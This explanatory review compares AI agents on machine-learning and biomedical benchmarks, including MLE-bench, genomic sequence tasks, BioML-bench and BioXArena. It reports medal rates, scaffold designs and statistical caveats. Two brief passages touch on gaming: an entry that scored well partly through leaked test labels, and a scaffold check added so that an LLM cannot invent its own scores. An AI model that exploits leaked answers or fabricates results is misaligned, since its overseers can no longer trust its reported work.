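| Feb 2026 | Disarray | Four models together | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

Disarray scores far higher than MLEvolve, but its developers say it used test labels that a few of the competitions leak by mistake. It also combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so readers cannot tell from the leaderboard how much of its lead came from the leaks. MLEvolve has no leakage mark, but this means only that its developers reported no leakage. Its 61.3 per cent is still the safer figure for early 2026.

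*Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) presents Iris, a scaffold that reached 64.9 per cent in 12-hour runs with Claude Opus 4.6. Iris made valid submissions in all 75 competitions, whereas the best agent in 2024 made one in 82.8 per cent of runs. Of Iris's submissions, 76.0 per cent beat the median human entry. On data like these, strong agents therefore rarely end a run without a valid submission, and they differ mainly in how well their models predict.

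*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the 80 per cent result. Its scaffold, Praxist, runs groups of agents in rounds. Each agent in a group tests a different idea, and the next round inherits a record of which ideas worked and how good the evidence was. Praxist won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions, 49 of them gold. In the same study, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 won 55 medals (73.3 per cent), 34 of them gold. The models in Praxist cost about $41 per competition, and Claude Code cost about $512. Although Claude Code is a general coding agent with no special search method, it did better than any leaderboard entry without a leakage mark.

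Some other high figures come from easier tests. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72 per cent, but it counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal. Extra attempts can raise the medal rate a great deal. In 2024, o1-preview's rate was 16.9 per cent with one run and 34.1 per cent with the best of eight. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.7 per cent, but only on a subset of the competitions.

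Progress on Lite has slowed. The best leaderboard entries that Kim and colleagues list from June 2026 scored 80.3 per cent, the same as MLEvolve in February. In October, *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in its own scaffold, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 77.3 per cent. One competition is worth 4.5 percentage points on Lite, and Kim and colleagues treat differences of less than five points as noise. Lite therefore no longer distinguishes well between the strongest agents.

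OpenAI plans a second version of MLE-bench that will repair the flawed competitions. In October 2026, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé found that the original scripts still had the known faults, and they repaired four competitions themselves (*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*).

### Does high complexity mean difficult data?

MLEvolve's medal rate falls from 80.3 per cent on low-complexity competitions to 57.9 per cent on medium and 42.2 per cent on high. Iris shows nearly the same pattern, with 80.3, 64.0 and 44.4 per cent. Complexity here means the number of hours an engineer would need, which can be high for many reasons, so the falls are not necessarily due to messier data. Two of the medium-complexity competitions, for example, have datasets that are not heterogeneous. In one, the task is to predict the word missing from a sentence, with 30 million sentences for training.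 The other has a table of about six million readings from ventilators.

The complexity groups are not a reliable guide to what agents find hard. Eight of the 26 leaderboard entries, all from 2024 and 2025, have a higher medal rate on high-complexity competitions than on medium-complexity ones. AIDE with o1-preview is one of them. The groups reflect the work needed for a sensible solution, but a medal depends on beating other teams, and a competition that takes days of engineering may have attracted few strong entrants.

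More recent agents seem to have hit a limit on the high-complexity competitions. Of the eight leaderboard entries since December 2025, six won medals in 40 to 42 per cent of their high-complexity runs, which is about six of the 15 competitions. The same six entries ranged from 45 to 63 per cent on medium complexity. These entries use different scaffolds and several models, so the remaining high-complexity competitions probably have something in common that better search does not fix. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it cannot show what they have in common.

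Medal rates differed by type of data. In 2024 Chan and colleagues found that AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 42.9 per cent of runs on signal processing, 18.9 per cent on tables and 17.9 per cent on image classification. It won none on object detection, image segmentation or video, and none of the six agents they tested won any on multimodal data. But the 75 competitions cover so many types of data that there are only a few of each, and the models are two years old.

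Limited newer evidence suggests that mixed data no longer prevent a strong agent from succeeding. Brilliantov and colleagues ran an experiment on memory that included a competition to recognise gestures from several kinds of recording, after removing answers that had been left in its test files. They cut the agent's context window to about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so the scaffold had to summarise the history each time the window filled up. The agent won medals in this competition, but it needed an average of 12.5 summaries before the first one, compared with averages of 1.2 to 4.2 in the six other competitions where it won medals. The mixed data may have made the work longer without making it impossible, though this is one competition and only four runs.

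### Better models or better scaffolds?

The backbone models and the scaffolds both changed between 2024 and 2026, so the rise in medal rates could come from either. The leaderboard has some pairs of entries in which only one of them differs:

| Held fixed | Changed | Medal rate, all 75 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, 24 hours | GPT-4o to o1-preview | 8.6% to 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent, 24 hours | o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | 22.4% to 30.2% |
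| o1-preview, 24 hours | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% to 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | ML-Master to InternAgent | 29.3% to 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% to 59.6% |
| PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours to 24 hours | 52.0% to 61.3% |

Better models and better scaffolds both seem to have helped, and the largest gain in the table comes from a scaffold. But these comparisons are not controlled, because teams used different hardware and R&D-Agent may itself have improved in the months between its two entries. Running time also matters. PiEvolve gained 9.3 points from another 12 hours, more than some teams gained from a new scaffold.

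Brilliantov and colleagues gave every agent in each comparison the same GPU, time limit and backbone model. They used up to 30 of the 75 competitions, mostly of medium complexity. They first compared an LLM that could only write a script and read the error messages, as in older scaffolds, with one that could open files and run commands itself, allowing six hours for each attempt. With strong models, this extra access improved results more than anything else they tried. They then tested four rules for searching among solutions in 24-hour runs, from always refining the latest one to starting afresh every time, and found no statistically significant difference between them. Adding helper agents did not produce a significant gain either.

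Brilliantov and colleagues' final agent, Malena, runs as one long session with a few simple tools. With GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, Malena won medals in 62.5 per cent of runs, compared with 47.1 per cent for the best published scaffold they tested. No published scaffold significantly outperformed Malena with any of the strong models. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, MLEvolve did better on average, although the confidence intervals for the medal rate overlapped. Elaborate scaffolds probably helped more in 2024 and 2025 because they did work that the models of the time could not. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned Malena better than the other scaffolds, but they also fixed bugs in those scaffolds before testing them.

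The results from Du, Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their scaffold, the ten models' medal rates on Lite ranged from 37.9 to 77.3 per cent. They also list results for nine of the models in Claude Code or Codex. The effect of changing the scaffold ranged from a loss of 13.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.6, but for five of the nine models the difference was about one competition or less, and for Kimi-K3 there was none.

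They also trained one of the weaker models, Qwen3.6-35B, for this work. It first learned from recorded runs by other models, then practised on past Kaggle competitions. It received a reward after each experiment, with the largest rewards for submissions good enough for a medal. The trained model, MLExpert, won medals in 72.7 per cent of the Lite competitions, up from 37.9 per cent with the same scaffold. The researchers excluded training tasks that overlapped with MLE-bench, so the gain does not come from training on the test competitions.

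Scaffolds may still affect how good the best solutions are. Iris and an earlier scaffold, AIBuildAI, both used Claude Opus 4.6, and their overall medal rates were close, at 64.9 and 63.1 per cent. But Iris won gold in 39.1 per cent of runs and AIBuildAI in 25.8 per cent, even though Iris had half as much time. A gap of 13 points over 75 competitions is hard to explain by chance alone, even though gold rates are noisy (see "What counts as success?").

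### Wider collections of competitions

Seventy-five competitions is a small set, and developers have studied it closely for two years. MLE-Dojo has more than 200 competitions, and some of the recorded runs MLExpert learned from were on MLE-Dojo tasks.

DSGym adds 38 easy competitions, mostly from Kaggle's practice series, and 54 hard ones. Nie and colleagues used a program to collect 276 competitions that closed after 2017, then kept those with clear goals, CSV submissions, less than 15 GB of data and little overlap with Lite. Kaggle still accepts entries to all of them, so an agent gets an official score on the original test set, which avoids the problem of new test sets in MLE-bench. Some of the hard competitions involve molecules or how single cells change when researchers disturb them.

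The section "What counts as success?" gave GPT-5.1's results on Lite and on this hard set. The averages over all ten configurations of larger models that Nie and colleagues tested in January 2026 show a similar fall:

| | Lite | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 86.4% | 72.1% |
| Medals | 14.5% | 2.2% |

The agents produced valid submissions less often on the hard set than on Lite, but this explains little of the fall in medals. If valid submissions had won medals at the same rate as on Lite, the overall medal rate would have been about $14.5 \times 72.1 / 86.4 \approx 12.1$ per cent. The rest of the fall, from about 12 per cent to 2, comes from valid submissions whose predictions were too poor to win a medal. The hard competitions are also newer than those in Lite and have stronger human competitors, so unusual data may account for only part of the difference.

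## What happened when agents were given genomic sequences?

In 2024, AIDE made a valid submission in most of its runs on MLE-bench with its best backbone model. In June 2025, Martinek and colleagues ran AIDE on six datasets of DNA and RNA sequences, and it delivered a working model in only 3 of 30 runs. Their own scaffold, Agentomics-ML, did so in 28 of 30 with the same backbone model, GPT-4.1. The details of the experiment suggest that the biological data explain only part of the failures, and that the test's requirements and the design of the scaffolds mattered a great deal.

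### Six datasets of DNA and RNA

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and RNA has U in place of T. The five DNA datasets come from *Genomic benchmarks* (Grešová, Martinek and colleagues, 2023), a collection assembled from published studies and public databases. The sixth dataset, AGO2_CLASH_Hejret, contains pairs of RNA sequences.

| Dataset | What the model has to recognise | Samples | Length in letters |
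|---|---|---|---|
| Human enhancers (Cohn) | Enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate a gene, sometimes from far away | 27,791 | 500 |
| Human enhancers (Ensembl) | Enhancers, from a different source | 154,842 | Varies, median 269 |
| Human promoters | Promoters, the regions where cells start to read a gene | 36,131 | 251 |
| Human open chromatin | Loosely packed DNA that other molecules can reach | 174,756 | Varies, median 315 |
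| Fruit-fly enhancers | Enhancers | 6,914 | Varies, median 2,142 |
| AGO2 | Whether two pieces of RNA bind to each other | About 8,200 for training | Two sequences per sample |

The genomic datasets are fairly tidy. Each has two classes of equal or nearly equal size, and an agent can read the sequences as plain text. The datasets show only one of the five properties that make a dataset heterogeneous: some samples vary in length or come in pairs.

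The AGO2 dataset is the most unusual. Each example pairs a microRNA with a possible binding site. *MiRformer* (Gu, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a microRNA as an RNA of about 22 letters that binds to a messenger RNA and stops the cell from making protein from it. AGO2 is the protein that brings a microRNA and its binding site together. The dataset is based on CLASH, a laboratory method in which biologists join a microRNA to the piece of RNA it has bound and read both. CLASH gives them only pairs that bind, so someone has to construct the pairs that do not.

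Sammut, Gresova and colleagues (2025), in *miRBench*, found that an earlier version of the dataset had a flaw in how its negative pairs were made. Some microRNAs were much more common among the binding pairs than among the others. A simple model that saw only the microRNA, and so could learn nothing about binding, reached an average precision of about 0.75, where guessing gives about 0.5. To calculate average precision, sort the test pairs by the model's confidence and go down the list:

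$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

At each point, $R_n$ is the share of all binding pairs that have been found so far, and $P_n$ is the share of pairs so far that bind.

Sammut and colleagues rebuilt the negative pairs so that each microRNA family was equally common in both classes. On the rebuilt data, a model given only the microRNA scored 0.39, and one given only the binding site scored 0.50. The first score is below chance because the families are balanced across the whole dataset, so a family with slightly too many binding pairs in the training set has too few in the test set. A model that learns the training imbalance therefore tends to predict the wrong class on the test set. In this corrected dataset, which Martinek and colleagues used, a model has to learn how the two sequences interact.

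### Which methods delivered a working script?

Martinek and colleagues ran each method five times on each dataset. A run succeeded if it produced a working inference script. They gave every method the same basic prompt, adjusted slightly to help the other methods succeed, and otherwise left AIDE and Data Interpreter at their default settings. The table gives the number of successes in 30 runs.

| Backbone model | One-shot | Data Interpreter | AIDE | Agentomics-ML |
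|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 | 1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 28 |

Agentomics-ML's completion rate was 93.3 per cent and AIDE's was 10 per cent. Data Interpreter's ranged from zero to 16.7 per cent, depending on the underlying language model. One-shot code from o4-mini reached 56.7 per cent, higher than either of the older agents.

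That last comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because neither has a result with o4-mini. GPT-4.1 was the worst of the seven models at one-shot code, with a single success, and both agents did better with it. But across the six models with results for both methods, Data Interpreter completed 13 of 180 runs, while one-shot code completed 27. Both methods were given the same sequences, so the difficulty of the sequences cannot explain why adding an agent led to about half as many successes.

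Varying sequence length doesn't explain the failures well either. One-shot code worked in 17 per cent of runs on the two DNA datasets with a fixed length, and in 30 per cent on the three where length varies. AIDE and Data Interpreter together showed the opposite pattern, working in 16 per cent of runs on fixed lengths and 5 per cent on varying ones. Varying length may have caused trouble for these two scaffolds, but the numbers of runs are small (see "How much of the drop comes from the tests themselves?").

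The AGO2 dataset is the best evidence that the data mattered. Agentomics-ML completed all five runs on it, while every other method failed all five, for a total of 70 failures. The failures are more likely to come from having to handle two sequences per sample, one of them of varying length, than from the biology. A script that ignored one of the sequences would have predicted no better than chance but still counted as a success, so the need to model an interaction between them does not explain why the runs produced no working model. Martinek and colleagues do not break down the errors on this dataset, so this explanation remains a guess.

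### Why Agentomics-ML finished its runs

Agentomics-ML runs automatic checks between steps. One is a trial run of the inference script, which is almost the same as the study's definition of success, so an agent that finishes all the steps has already shown that its script runs. Jiang and colleagues designed AIDE to find the program with the best validation score, which does not require an inference script. Martinek and colleagues attribute most of AIDE's failures to programming errors and to missing scripts or files for inference, but they don't say how many failures had each cause. Some of the failed runs may therefore have produced a trained model.

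Agentomics-ML can also repeat all the steps, using the LLM's advice from the previous round, and it keeps the model with the best validation score. Martinek and colleagues tested the system with and without this feedback. Both versions completed 28 of 30 runs and had matching completion rates on every dataset, so the repeated rounds do not explain why the runs finished. The checked steps are the most likely reason, but nobody ran Agentomics-ML without the checks, and its agent also had more freedom than AIDE's to inspect files and run commands. Brilliantov and colleagues later found that this kind of access helped strong models on Kaggle tasks more than any other change they tried.

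Both failed runs were on human promoters, the only dataset the team had used while developing the system, so there is no sign that tuning on it inflated the completion rate.

### How good were the predictions?

Feedback did seem to help with the quality of the models. The scores below are accuracy, except for AGO2, where they are average precision.

| Dataset | Mean without feedback | Mean with feedback | Best run with feedback | Published expert result |
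|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human enhancers (Cohn) | 0.698 | 0.729 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| Human enhancers (Ensembl) | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| Human promoters | 0.881 | 0.899 | 0.925 | 0.974 |
| Human open chromatin | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.825 |
| Fruit-fly enhancers | 0.673 | 0.715 | 0.736 | 0.586 |
| AGO2 | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.860 |

The improvement was statistically significant on two datasets, human enhancers (Cohn) with p = 0.011 and open chromatin with p = 0.022. Neither result passes the threshold of about 0.008 that corrects for six comparisons. But all six means rose, which would happen once in 64 times if feedback had no effect.

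The published expert models perform better on five datasets. The gap is tiny for human enhancers (Cohn), but on promoters even the agent's best run had an error rate of 7.5 per cent, nearly three times the expert model's 2.6 per cent. The best-run column also overstates the agent's performance, because Martinek and colleagues picked each best run by its test score, which a user would not have.

The sixth dataset, fruit-fly enhancers, is the one where Agentomics-ML beat the experts, but the win means little because the expert score was low. That score, 0.586, comes from Grešová and colleagues, who trained the same small neural network for ten rounds on every dataset in their collection to give other researchers a starting point. Guessing would score 0.5. Six of the seven LLMs produced at least one working one-shot script for this dataset, and the best script from each scored between 0.650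 and 0.708. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) cites earlier work in which apparent progress depended on weak or poorly tuned baselines, and the enhancer result is a clear example. The expert score for AGO2 is not a very demanding standard either. Sammut and colleagues got it by retraining an existing network without changing its settings, and they caution that the network may not be the best one for the data.

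When the other methods produced a model, it was often about as good as those from Agentomics-ML. AIDE's two working models for promoters had a mean accuracy of 0.905, compared with 0.899 for Agentomics-ML. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's four one-shot scripts matched or beat Agentomics-ML on three datasets and did worse on fruit-fly enhancers. These models are too few for a firm comparison, but the large advantage of Agentomics-ML in 2025 was in how often it finished runs.

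There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of that advantage. Martinek and colleagues were testing their own system, and some of them had helped build the datasets. They call for an independent test, ideally on previously unpublished data. The backbone models also date from early 2025, so the failures are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

### The 2026 version

The same team has since rebuilt the system and described it in *Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026), released as a preprint in January and published in July. They tested it on 20 datasets: five of the six from 2025 (all but promoters), six on proteins and nine on drug discovery. The underlying language model was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They ran the system three times on each dataset, for eight hours per run on one GPU, at an average cost of $9.40 per run.

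The new version has seven steps, and a separate LLM agent handles each one. Each agent starts with an empty context and receives only short summaries of the earlier steps, which keeps long outputs from accumulating. The checks are also stricter. The scaffold confirms that the training and validation sets do not overlap, reruns the training script on a different subset of the data, and checks that the inference script makes a prediction for every sample. It also computes all the scores itself, so an LLM can't invent them. If an agent fails a check too many times, the system goes back to the first step.

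After each round, another LLM reads the summaries of all the rounds so far and plans the next. In the first four rounds, the agents try only simple models. For the first half of the run, the agents may change how they split the data, but the scaffold compares only models that used the latest split. Otherwise, a model could rank first just because its validation set was easier.

All 60 runs succeeded under a stricter definition than before, which required predictions, a working software environment, an inference script and a script for retraining the model. But completing a run had become easier for all methods. On the five genomic datasets, one-shot code from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max produced predictions in 80 per cent of runs. In 2025, o4-mini had succeeded in 56 per cent of runs on the same datasets, though success then required a working inference script. Biomni, a general biomedical agent, completed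 every run with the new backbone, including those on the AGO2 dataset, where only one method had succeeded a year earlier.

The methods now differed in how well their models predicted. Martinek and colleagues collected every published test result they could find for the genomic datasets and ranked the agents against them. Counting only successful runs, Agentomics beat 60 per cent of the published results on average, Biomni 31 per cent and one-shot code 22 per cent. All three used the same backbone, so the scaffold seems to have made a difference to quality.

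| Dataset | 2025 mean | 2026 mean | 2026 best of three | Best expert result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human enhancers (Cohn) | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Human enhancers (Ensembl) | 0.827 | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Human open chromatin | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Fruit-fly enhancers | 0.715 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.686 |
| AGO2 | 0.726 | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.860 |

The search for published results found a better expert score for fruit-fly enhancers, 0.686 instead of 0.586. Agentomics still beats it easily, this time even in its worst run. The fruit-fly result is now one of the most convincing, though it was close to meaningless in 2025.

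In the best AGO2 run, the agent began with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then tried decision trees and standard neural networks. Later it arrived at a suitable representation by turning each pair of sequences into a grid, with one sequence along each side and a mark in every cell where the two letters can pair. A binding site then appears as a diagonal line of marks, which a neural network can learn to detect. Experts use a similar grid for this problem. Martinek and colleagues had not given the agent the idea, although the backbone model may have been trained on papers that describe it. The final model combined five earlier groups of models, weighted by how much each contributed.

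### Did Agentomics beat the experts?

Martinek and colleagues report that Agentomics set a record on 11 of the 20 datasets: all six on proteins, three of the five on genomics and two of the nine on drug discovery. That count uses the best of three runs on each dataset, chosen by test score. The mean score of the three runs beats the expert result on only five datasets and ties it on one, and the worst run beats it on two. Of the 60 runs, 19 set a record, so a single run has roughly a one in three chance of doing so, and a much lower chance on drug data.

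Results can vary widely between runs. On a dataset about mutations in the coronavirus spike protein, where the score measures how well the model ranks the mutations, the three runs scored from 0.247 to 0.934, and the expert result was 0.747. Martinek and colleagues found that validation scores predicted test scores less well in the weakest 15 per cent of runs, with a median correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.97 for the rest. Most of these weak runs had also completed fewer rounds than the other runs on the same dataset.

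Unlike many agents, those in Agentomics had ready access to foundation models, large networks that have learned general patterns from huge numbers of unlabelled sequences. The developers had already downloaded a set of these models, and the agents could look up example code for using them. A fifth of the final models in the best runs used a foundation model, and those models placed higher on the leaderboards. In *NatureBench* (2026), an agent with GPT-5.5 worked on 19 genomic prediction tasks at once and made 258 submissions. Its best submission, the 220th, still scored below the published result. The agent had trained its sequence models from scratch, while the published method began with large-scale pretraining on DNA.

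How well a pretrained model does on a new task depends heavily on the settings used to adapt it. In *GenomeHarness*, Long, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with GPT-5.5 one hour per task to improve the training settings of two pretrained DNA models. The agent could not change the data, the model or the metric. It improved the test score in 47 of 52 combinations of model and task. Four of the tasks were DNA datasets from the 2025 study. On one task about types of enhancer, the standard settings scored an average of 0.30, where guessing gives 0 and 1 is perfect, and the score varied widely between repeats. The agent's settings scored 0.50 every time, to within about 0.003. Tuning settings is a much narrower job than running a whole experiment, but these gains suggest that some published results can be beaten because their authors used default settings.

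The claim that Agentomics outperforms other agents in every field is less secure. For proteins and drugs, Martinek and colleagues took the other agents' scores from an earlier benchmark instead of rerunning them with the new backbone. The lead in drug discovery was also small: Agentomics beat 34 per cent of the expert entries, Biomni 33 per cent and AIDE 31 per cent. In the earlier benchmark, where a run only had to produce predictions, AIDE completed 75 per cent of its runs on proteins and 81 per cent on drugs. These rates are far above its 10 per cent in 2025, which is another reason to think that the inference script caused a large share of its failures.

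In an outside test, *DrugSAGE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran Agentomics, Claude Code, MLEvolve and AIRA-dojo on 22 drug-property datasets, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone. Agentomics ranked below the other three and did not come first on any dataset. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own system, which came first, but they had no obvious reason to favour Claude Code over Agentomics. Drug discovery was also the weakest field for Agentomics in its developers' own tests. The developers point out that none of its drug runs tried a graph neural network, a type of model that treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and is common among the leading expert entries.

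Martinek and colleagues did not remove parts of the 2026 system one at a time either, so it is still unclear how much the checks, the planning and the foundation models each contribute. The system accepts only CSV tables. None of its 60 successful runs involved opening a medical scan or an h5ad file, or combining several kinds of measurement in one model.

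## How do results differ across kinds of biomedical data?

Two benchmarks include data other than the plain tables that Agentomics can read. BioML-bench has 24 tasks in four fields, and BioXArena has 76 tasks in nine. The best recent agents produce valid predictions on nearly all of these tasks, including those with scans and single-cell files, so most of their lost points now come from the quality of the predictions. The two benchmarks rank the fields differently. Drug discovery is the second weakest of the four fields on BioML-bench, while chemical biology, which covers much the same ground, has the highest scores on BioXArena. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks score agents.

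### First results on BioML-bench

Miller, Greenig and colleagues released BioML-bench in 2025. As *BioAgent Bench* (2026) describes it, an agent has to read a task description, build a pipeline, train models and submit predictions. The tasks come from existing public benchmarks and competitions:

| Field | Tasks | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 9 | Therapeutics Data Commons, Polaris | Does a molecule block hERG, a channel that the heart needs? |
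| Protein engineering | 6 | ProteinGym | How do mutations change a protein's stability? |
| Single-cell data | 5 | Open Problems | Which types of cell signal to each other? |
| Imaging | 4 | Kaggle | Does a tissue image show cancer? |

The main measure is each agent's percentile on a leaderboard of public human entries. Martinek and colleagues list the original results of four agents in two of the fields. These percentiles cover only successful runs. The columns headed "failures as zero" show each percentile multiplied by the completion rate.

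| Agent | Protein: completed | Percentile | Failures as zero | Drugs: completed | Percentile | Failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 75.0% | 36.0 | 27.0 | 80.6% | 31.1 | 25.0 |
| Biomni | 100% | 29.9 | 29.9 | 100% | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| MLAgentBench | 100% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 100% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| STELLA | 87.5% | 15.4 | 13.5 | 91.7% | 12.3 | 11.3 |

In protein engineering, AIDE leads Biomni on completed runs but falls behind it when failed runs are counted. Both have standard errors of about 11 points, so neither ranking is reliable. There is clearer evidence that all four agents performed poorly in 2025. On average, none beat 40 per cent of the human entries in either field, even though two of them completed every run.

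### A team of agents without a manager

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports far higher percentiles with a system of nine agents. Three "analysts" study past results and propose experiments. The other six each take a proposal from a queue, change the code of the current best model, train the new version and record the result. All nine post to a shared forum, where they criticise proposals before the system uses GPU time to test them. A shared record lists the ideas that have failed. The agents divide themselves into teams with separate lines of research, and they regroup when progress stalls.

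Because all the agents build on the same best model, one lucky result could mislead the whole group. The system therefore has a rule for accepting a new best model. Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's gain in validation score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between repeats of the same code. If $\Delta > 2\sigma$, the system accepts the candidate at once. If $0 < \Delta \le 2\sigma$, it trains the candidate again with a new random seed and accepts it only if both versions beat the current best. It estimates $\sigma$ from $n$ pairs of repeats. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two scores in pair $i$, then

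$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{2n}$$

If three pairs differ by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, then $\sigma$ is 0.01, and any gain above 0.02 needs no repeat. The rule protects against lucky seeds, but it protects less against overfitting to the validation data, because the repeat normally uses the same data.

Gao and colleagues compared the team with Biomni and with Autoresearch, in which a single agent proposes and tests one change after another. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same computing resources for experiments, though the team used more LLM tokens than Autoresearch. The table gives mean percentiles, with standard errors in brackets.

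| Field | Biomni | Autoresearch | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | 93.9 (3.8) | 97.0 (3.0) | 97.0 (3.0) |
| Single-cell data | 78.0 (10.2) | 86.0 (9.8) | 88.0 (9.7) |
| Drug discovery | 47.9 (10.8) | 46.2 (10.6) | 64.5 (8.4) |
| Imaging | 19.0 (10.8) | 39.6 (21.8) | 45.8 (22.2) |
| All 24 tasks | 60.9 | 66.1 (7.4) | 74.4 (6.2) |

AutoScientists completed all 24 tasks, so its low percentiles in imaging and drug discovery are due entirely to the quality of its predictions. The nine drug discovery tasks account for 83 per cent of its lead over Autoresearch.

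Biomni's percentile in protein engineering rose from 29.9 in the original 2025 results to 93.9 in this evaluation a year later. The six tasks and their data were the same both times, so the newer backbone model and the computing resources probably account for most of the rise.

### What the percentiles depend on

AutoScientists's 97.0 in protein engineering is what five percentiles of 100 and one of 81.8 would average. The 81.8 was for the coronavirus spike protein, the dataset on which Agentomics's results varied so much between runs. With five tasks apparently at the maximum, the field's scores can no longer separate strong agents. The scoring in this field is also easier. Gao and colleagues hid the test labels in the other fields but scored protein engineering by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test data, so agents may have been able to tune their models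 on the same data that decided their percentile.

A separate experiment provides better evidence of the system's ability with proteins. Gao and colleagues gave the agents Kermut, an expert method for predicting the effects of mutations, and let them improve it on the spike protein alone. The researchers then applied the new method, unchanged, to all 217 datasets in the ProteinGym benchmark. The mean rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.657 to 0.700, although the mean squared error became slightly worse. This task was easier than starting from raw data, because the agents began with working code.

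In drug discovery, a small difference in score can change a percentile greatly. On the hERG task, one version of AutoScientists had an AUROC of 0.843 and beat 43 per cent of the human entries, while another had 0.867 and beat 86 per cent. All the percentiles that Gao and colleagues give for this task are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the leaderboard has only about seven entries and that the second version beat just three more of them than the first.

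The imaging result comes from only four tasks. A standard error of 22 points means the percentiles had a standard deviation of about 44, so the system must have beaten most human entries on some imaging tasks and very few on others. Gao and colleagues attribute the low average to the need to train larger models for images. Kenia and colleagues test agents on a broader set of medical images (see "What happens with medical images?").

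All three systems had their second-highest percentile on single-cell data, even though these data often come in h5ad files and vary between laboratories. This suggests that awkward data are not enough to explain a low ranking. It doesn't show that the data were easy to model, since a percentile depends on how strong the human entries were.

### Nine kinds of data on BioXArena

*BioXArena* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of data and does not use human leaderboards. For each task, an agent has two hours and one GPU to predict the hidden labels of test samples. It has no internet access but may use a local store of biomedical knowledge. The benchmark converts each task's metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and counts a failed run as 0, so the average score is penalised for failures. In May 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 agent configurations, and MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1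 Pro scored highest, at 0.666.

*BioDyad* (Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 0.738 in September with GPT-5.6 Sol. BioDyad keeps MLEvolve's search method and adds an agent that searches biomedical databases and tools for anything useful to the task. The system also keeps a memory of what happened when it tried each idea, and it puts each program through a series of checks (see "Why do runs end without a working model?").

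The column headed "No skill = 0.5" needs some explanation. The task list of BioXArena gives the metric for each task. On AUROC, random guessing scores about 0.5. Many other tasks use a correlation $r$ between predictions and true values, which runs from −1 to 1. Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues convert Pearson correlations to the common scale with

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{2}$$

so predictions that have no relation to the truth also score 0.5. The column counts the tasks with metrics of this kind, assuming that the benchmark converts rank correlations in the same way.

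| Field | Example | Tasks | No skill = 0.5 | BioDyad with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical biology | How strongly does a molecule bind to a protein? | 8 | 6 | 0.926 |
| Single-cell | What type of cell is this? | 10 | 4 | 0.861 |
| Structure | What shape does a protein fold into? | 8 | 4 | 0.815 |
| Sequence | Does a mutation cause disease? | 10 | 8 | 0.776 |
| Perturbation dynamics | How does a drug change a cell's gene activity? | 8 | 7 | 0.776 |
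| Text-integrated | What does a pathology image show? | 8 | 2 | 0.671 |
| Imaging | Where are the organs in a scan? | 8 | 2 | 0.666 |
| Phenotype-disease | How advanced is a patient's Alzheimer's disease? | 8 | 4 | 0.594 |
| Network biology | Do two proteins interact? | 8 | 6 | 0.521 |

### Is 0.52 better than guessing?

On network biology, BioDyad does little better than guessing. Five of the eight tasks use AUROC and one uses a Pearson correlation, so an agent with no skill would average 0.5 on those six. The other two ask for the pathway or the protein complex to which a protein belongs, and their metric is accuracy. If an unskilled agent has an average accuracy of $a$ on those two, its score for the whole field is

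$$\frac{6 \times 0.5 + 2a}{8} = 0.375 + 0.25a$$

An agent that got 30 per cent right by always naming the most common category would therefore score 0.45. BioDyad's 0.521 could come from 58 per cent accuracy on those two tasks and no skill on the other six, or from a little skill on each task, and the average doesn't show which.

Other agents in this field have unusually similar scores. Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues list 14 configurations with a range of backbone models and scaffolds, and eight of them score between 0.507 and 0.511. No other field has such a cluster. The tasks themselves probably limit the scores, perhaps because the inputs contain too little information about the answers, so a better agent may not score higher.

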